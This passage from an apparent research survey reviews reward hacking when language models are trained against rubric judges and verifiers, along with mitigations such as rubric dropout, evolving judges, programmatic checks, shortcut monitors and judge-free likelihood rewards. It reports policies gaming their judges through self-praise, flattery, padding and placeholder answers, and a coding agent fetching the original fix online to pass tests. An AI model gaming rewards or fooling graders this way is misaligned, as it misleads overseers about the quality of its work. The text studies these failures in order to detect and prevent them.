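Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds an exploit sooner when good answers already contain it, because rewarding those answers also reinforces the exploit. Six runs are a small sample, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. A developer who checks only the first few hundred training steps could therefore miss the most harmful exploit.

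How fast an exploit spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked, Qwen3-4B used the three-part format 66% of the time and produced each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The format exploit was also the only one that didn't spread quickly once it had begun.

General benchmarks didn't always show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. The researchers suspect that some exploits also raise scores from the benchmark's judge.

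The researchers also built an agent to find where exploitation began, using only the training questions, rubrics, answers and total scores. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases. Self-praise can look harmless in a single answer, and it becomes suspicious only when it spreads over hundreds of steps. Every run in this test contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

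Policies have learned similar tricks without anyone planting a bias. Wang and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) among several projects that ran into self-praise, flattery or excessive length. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (2025) found that models wrote long evaluations praising their own answers to fool the judge, and added criteria against this.

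### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric lets the policy earn the same credit with the same trick at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by randomly ignoring some criteria each time they calculated the reward. They graded all attempts at a question in the same step on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

They measured exploitation throughout training, with GPT-4o-mini providing the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the same answers to test questions, which came from different question sets than the training data. Credit was counted as undeserved when GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Claude rejected. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the last two columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

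| Field | Criteria dropped | Claude's highest score | Claude's later score | Undeserved credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria from the rubric slowed the fall in score but did not stop it. By step 600 in science, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropping criteria. Results for smaller policies were mixed, and each setting was run once.

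With the full rubric, the policy's later answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. Dropping criteria helped most with requirements for real content, such as comparing findings or explaining their limitations.

Yang and colleagues offer a statistical explanation, which they treat as an intuition and not an established cause. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal from an answer that relies on one trick.

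Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further.

They also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's attempts differ. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a later score of 27.0% in medicine and undeserved credits on 42.2% of criteria. The criteria that best separate a policy's attempts may be the ones it is learning to exploit.

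Both judges in these experiments used rubrics, so the results are limited evidence about faults that the rubrics leave out. If a rubric has no penalty for a fault, randomly removing criteria won't add one.

### Updating the rubric or the judge

Another approach is to change the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that a rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only once the policy has changed.

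Updating the rubric addresses the missing penalties more directly than random dropping does, because a new criterion can penalize a policy that starts praising its own answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics as something still to test, so they haven't yet applied their exploitation measure to this method. DR-Tulu's HealthBench score, reported earlier, doesn't show whether the method prevents exploitation either, because a benchmark score can rise while a policy exploits its judge.

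The judge can also learn alongside the policy. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared a verifier that kept training with one that stayed fixed. As the policy improved, the fixed verifier made more errors and the updated one made fewer. Policies trained with the updated verifier also did better on all five benchmarks. However, the method doesn't use rubrics, and the error rate combines false acceptances with false rejections, so the result doesn't isolate exploitation.

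Updating a judge can create a new problem if the judge is also the policy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the model can then raise its reward by grading more leniently instead of writing better answers. An outside standard, such as the checkable tasks used to train Kimi K2's critic, can help prevent lenient grading.

### Using programs for part of the rubric

Rubrics often contain criteria that a program can check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used programs to check such criteria when training a model to answer questions about images. For a criterion such as the time shown on a clock, a language model extracted the time from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. A judge marked only the criteria that needed interpretation.

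The model that extracts the policy's answer isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value and attribute it to the policy, as an earlier verifier did when the response was only a bracket. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, so neither can work out the answer itself.

The method also divides criteria into essential and additional ones. Failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. If the correct dose were essential in the earlier sodium bicarbonate example, an answer that recommended an overdose would get no reward, no matter how many extra sentences it included.

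To test the grader, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows how often different versions of the grader gave undeserved credit on three of the four kinds.

| Version of the grader | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can also see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
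| Can also see the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four versions of the grader were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate. The version without a program was the most accurate, so testing on ordinary answers alone would have favored it even though it was easier to fool.

The trained policies also did better on benchmarks. With three different training sets, average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for standard RLVR. But Yu and colleagues measured false positives only on the answers they had constructed. They didn't track how often the policy received undeserved credit during training, so the benchmark gains could come from more detailed feedback as much as from resistance to exploitation. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the averages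 don't show any later decline, although on many benchmarks their method held its gains for longer than RLVR did.

### Whether every fixed verifier is eventually outgrown

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy keeps improving. People can't fully specify what they want, so any test, rubric or judge measures only a substitute for it. Training rewards the policy for finding differences between the substitute and the real goal, and a more capable policy can find more of them. The team concludes that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

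Their main evidence comes from coding agents, which earn reward when a software fix passes a set of tests. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent looked for the original fix online instead of working it out. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

The team added a monitor that reads a record of everything the agent did and penalizes known shortcuts. Another model periodically reviewed recent attempts, and the team added any recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

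| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so anyone looking only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

These figures measure exploitation directly, but they rely on the same monitor that penalized the agent in training. If the agent learned a shortcut the monitor couldn't recognize, the monitor would count it as an honest pass. The comparison also doesn't show that updating the monitor's list mattered, because the team didn't report a run with a fixed list.

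In a second experiment, judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots. They gave higher scores to longer code, and the policy learned to write increasingly long code. The team replaced them with a judge that evaluates what happens when a program clicks and types on the page in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and scores on test questions were higher. This supports giving judges better evidence, but it doesn't show that verifiers need continual updates, because the new judge also stayed fixed during training.

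More rules don't always make a judge better. Refining the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects raised its accuracy at picking the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding a long list of further prohibitions and procedures lowered it to 59.6%. Repeatedly patching a judge's prompt could therefore make the judge less accurate at ordinary grading. The evaluation was static and didn't measure exploitation.

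Some fixed verifiers have held up through an entire training run. The exploitation rate with gpt-oss-120b showed no upward trend, and no policy learned to exploit xVerify in the mathematics experiments. Those runs lasted only hundreds of steps and used policies with at most 7 billion parameters, so they can't rule out failure against a much stronger policy. But when Mahmoud and colleagues used the same weak judge with policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount at each size. This is limited evidence against the idea that more capable policies learn to exploit a judge faster.

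## Rewards computed without a judge

Another way to stop a policy from exploiting its judge is to train without one. Several methods reward the policy's reasoning according to how likely it makes the reference answer, so they don't need a model to grade the policy's answers.

The policy first reasons about the question. The training program cuts the response off where the final answer begins and inserts the reference answer there. It then runs the policy once over the combined text and reads off the probability of each token in the reference. The simplest reward multiplies these probabilities together:

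reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a question asks how long a 240 km journey takes at 80 km/h, and the reference answer is "3 hours". With made-up probabilities, two attempts would score as follows:

| Policy's reasoning | P("3") | P("hours") after "3" | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide distance by speed: 240 / 80 = 3." | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| "Subtract speed from distance: 240 − 80 = 160." | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.460 |

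Both rewards favor the correct reasoning without a judge comparing any answers. The two best-known methods differ mainly in which of the last two columns they use.

### VeriFree

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree, which uses the product. If "3 hours" is the only string that counts as correct, a policy that has written the first line of reasoning will give the right answer 85.5% of the time. An exact-match check would give it a reward of 1 or 0, averaging 0.855, whereas VeriFree gives it 0.855 every time. The researchers proved that this never increases the variance of the updates and usually reduces it. They reduced the variance further with RLOO, the algorithm Su and colleagues had used. Without RLOO, final accuracy was more than 3 points lower.

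Each VeriFree update also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning, weighted by the reward. If the reasoning wrongly ends with 7 apples when the reference answer is 6, VeriFree gives the example little weight. Some earlier methods would train the policy with full weight to write 6 anyway, which could teach it to ignore its reasoning.

VeriFree does not treat long answers differently. Zhou and colleagues removed low-quality questions from the *General-Reasoner* collection and kept only those whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000. They trained Qwen3 base models on these questions, once with VeriFree and once with General-Reasoner's verifier. The table shows accuracy (%) on two multiple-choice tests.

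| Model size | MMLU-Pro, verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier or slightly better. With the largest model, its biggest leads on MMLU-Pro were in computer science (7.6 points) and mathematics (3.5), while the verifier was slightly ahead in health, psychology and engineering. The verifier runs also included General-Reasoner's length penalty, which may have lowered their scores.

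### RLPR and longer answers

A product of token probabilities becomes tiny for long answers. If a reference has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities instead, which is also less sensitive to a single unexpected word. If one of three token probabilities rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product grows fivefold, but the average rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

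Some references are easy to guess without any reasoning, so RLPR subtracts the score the reference would get with none:

reward = max(0, average with reasoning − average without reasoning)

GRPO cancels any amount subtracted equally from every attempt's reward, so the effect must come from the cutoff at zero, which gives harmful reasoning the same reward as no reasoning. RLPR also drops questions whose attempts all earn similar rewards, using a threshold that follows the recent average spread in rewards.

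Averaging mattered most. Replacing it with the probability of the whole answer cut the policy's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Removing either the subtraction or the filter lowered the score by less than 3 points.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from *General-Reasoner*. The model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for General-Reasoner and 49.4% for VeriFree. General-Reasoner was trained on a larger set of questions that included mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its model-based verifier. A model trained on the same 77,000 questions with a rule-based verifier averaged 52.6%, one point below RLPR.

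They also checked the reward against human labels on 50 general questions and 50 math questions, with eight responses to each. They measured how often each method ranked a correct response above a wrong one, counting ties as half. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based verifier scored 0.61 on the general questions, General-Reasoner's verifier 0.69, and RLPR's reward about 0.90. Ties are common with yes-or-no verdicts, so the measure somewhat favors a continuous score. The evaluation is also static, because the responses came from a model that had not trained on this reward.

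### Correct answers in different words

Suppose a third attempt at the journey question reasons, "240 / 80 = 3 hours, which is 180 minutes." The policy is then likely to answer in minutes, so the probability of "3" might be only 0.20 and the VeriFree reward 0.19. The advantage relative to the average of the other two attempts is −0.25, so the policy learns to avoid correct reasoning because it leads to a different wording.

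Zhou and colleagues tested a partial remedy by adding equivalent reference answers to a set of math questions. This improved results only slightly and would be harder to do outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi write that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model-based verifiers but introduces the false negatives of exact matching.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, tackled the wording problem by scoring the answer the policy actually writes. Their method, CER, considers all the attempts at a question together:

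reward for answer a = Σ P(a | reasoning j) × P(reference | reasoning j) / Σ P(a | reasoning j)

Each sum runs over the attempts. The result is the average probability of the reference answer, weighted toward reasoning that also makes answer *a* likely. An answer therefore scores well if the reasoning that leads to it would also lead to the reference. One question was whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer was "No". The policy worded this answer in ten different ways, and all earned some reward.

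The formula measures which answers tend to follow the same reasoning, not whether they agree in meaning. On a counting question with the answer 14, CER gave 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and almost nothing to 94. The researchers present this as useful graded feedback, but it gives partial credit to 13, which is wrong. CER also reaches its maximum of 1 only when the policy is certain to write the reference answer word for word, so it reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to copy the reference's wording.

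Xiao and colleagues compared five rewards on the same 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy (%) over four program-graded math tests and two multiple-choice tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
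| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |

CER did slightly better than the model-based verifier, but VeriFree did clearly worse, the opposite of the result in its own paper. VeriFree even scored below exact matching, which it should equal on average. Long reference answers may be the cause, since the researchers describe selecting questions by subject and difficulty but not by answer length. Dropping the judge didn't save time either, as training the smaller model took 57.5 hours with the verifier, 58.7 with VeriFree and 67.4 with CER. Using fewer attempts to calculate CER's reward cut its training time to 55.6 hours, with an average score of 48.0%.

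### Loss of variety

Rewarding a single reference answer could also make a policy's answers less varied. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, added a small bonus to RLPR's reward for answers that the policy finds somewhat less likely than the reference:

reward = 0.99 × r(reference) + 0.01 × gap, if the gap is at most r(reference) / 10

Here r is the average probability of an answer's tokens after the policy's reasoning, and the gap is r(reference) minus r(policy's answer), or zero if the difference is negative. When the gap is too large, the policy gets no bonus. If r(reference) is 0.8, the bonus is at most 0.0008, so it matters mainly when attempts are otherwise nearly tied.

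To test whether this helped, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers, then checked a sample of 2,000 by hand. The policy trained with DARL gave these rewordings a higher probability than the policy trained with RLPR did. On seven tests of logic, coding and writing, DARL averaged 46.5%, compared with 37.0% for RLPR.

The bonus accounts for only part of that gap. When the researchers removed it from their own training setup, the average on three of the tests fell from 62.6% to 59.2%. RLPR averaged about 52.8% on the same tests, so roughly two thirds of the difference came from something else.

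The evidence that RLPR reduces variety is also mixed. The randomness of its policy's output dropped early in training but rose again later. RLPR lowered one Llama model's score on a writing test from 66.3 to 53.5, while DARL raised it to 71.6. But training with a rule-based verifier lowered the score to 20.7, so other kinds of reward can damage writing too.

### Whether removing the judge removes exploitation

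Zhou and colleagues list susceptibility to reward hacking among the drawbacks of model-based verifiers, in both their preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026. VeriFree blocks the exploits that worked on judges. It replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer, so a policy gets no reward for writing "{" or "Thought process:" instead of an answer.

The reward still comes from a language model, the same one that is being trained. *NOVER* (2025), which introduces a related method, argues that this doesn't make the policy "both athlete and referee" because the reference answer is fixed. This is a good argument for VeriFree, whose reward is the probability that the policy will write the reference answer. The policy can raise that reward only by becoming more likely to give that answer, not by becoming a more lenient grader.

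A policy could memorize the training answers, but that can't explain all of VeriFree's gains, because a policy trained on questions outside mathematics also improved on math tests.

The argument is weaker for RLPR because the average of the token probabilities can be high even when the policy is unlikely to write the reference. Suppose the reference is "The claim is time-barred", but the policy's reasoning concludes that the claim is still valid. The policy might give "time" a probability of 0.02 and every other token at least 0.95. The average would be about 0.78, but the probability of the whole answer would be only about 0.02. Sound reasoning should still score higher, but most of the reward comes from words unrelated to the legal conclusion.

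Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Native Reasoning Models* that easy tokens can dominate the average and reward trivial or empty reasoning. They report that this can make the policy collapse, and propose giving more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without reasoning.

The clearest failure appears in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a study of long answers by researchers at Meta and two universities. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with several of these rewards. One was the logarithm of the answer's probability, which stays usable for long answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses this reward. The table shows results for a Llama model on mathematical proofs. Perplexity measures how surprising the reference answer is to the model, so lower is better.

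| Training | Perplexity of the reference | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| VeriFree's reward | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability, as in RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Ordinary supervised training, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

VeriFree's reward was too small for the policy to learn from. The other two made the reference more likely, but the policy almost stopped reasoning and performed no better than one trained to copy the references. The few remaining tokens include formatting.

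The reference answer did become more likely, so this isn't a false positive in the usual sense, but a method meant to teach reasoning had removed the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning was initially associated with a lower log-probability for the reference, which probably pushed the policy toward shorter reasoning. Penalties for short reasoning or for drifting from the starting model kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. On math questions with short answers, reasoning trained with the log-probability reward got shorter at first and then recovered.

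The study's version of RLPR's reward was the plain average, without the cutoff at zero. The study didn't test whether the cutoff helps, but it might, because it stops a policy from gaining reward by leaving out reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely.

*NOVER*'s length adjustment could create the opposite problem. It divides the average log-probability by 1 + log(reasoning length) before computing perplexity. If the average is −1, the adjusted perplexity is 1.35 with 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 with 1,000. A policy could therefore improve this part of its reward by padding its reasoning, even if the reference became no more likely. A separate bonus for reasoning that is both shorter and more effective than other attempts partly offsets this incentive.

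No long training run has tested whether these rewards stay tied to correct answers. VeriFree's run with the 8-billion-parameter model produced about 384,000 responses, 128 at each of about 3,000 steps. That is more than in the run that collapsed to "Thought process:", but only about a tenth of what the policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* produced before it began writing single brackets. During VeriFree's run, the probability of the reference answers and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose together (a correlation of 0.82), which is some evidence that the reward stayed tied to correctness over that length of training.

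Gupta and Joshi describe a related kind of reward, which uses the policy's confidence without any reference answer, that stayed stable for 150 steps in one study but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. A reference answer should make collapse less likely, but those collapses are still a reason not to assume stability from a short run.

All of these methods need a reference answer, so they can't replace rubrics. *NOVER* used single reference texts for story writing, and its 7-billion-parameter policy scored 50.8% on a story-writing test, compared with 37.9% after supervised training on the same examples. But on a question like the earlier one about chest pain, such a reward would be higher for replies that resemble the reference, and it couldn't identify a dangerous omission as worse than unusual wording.
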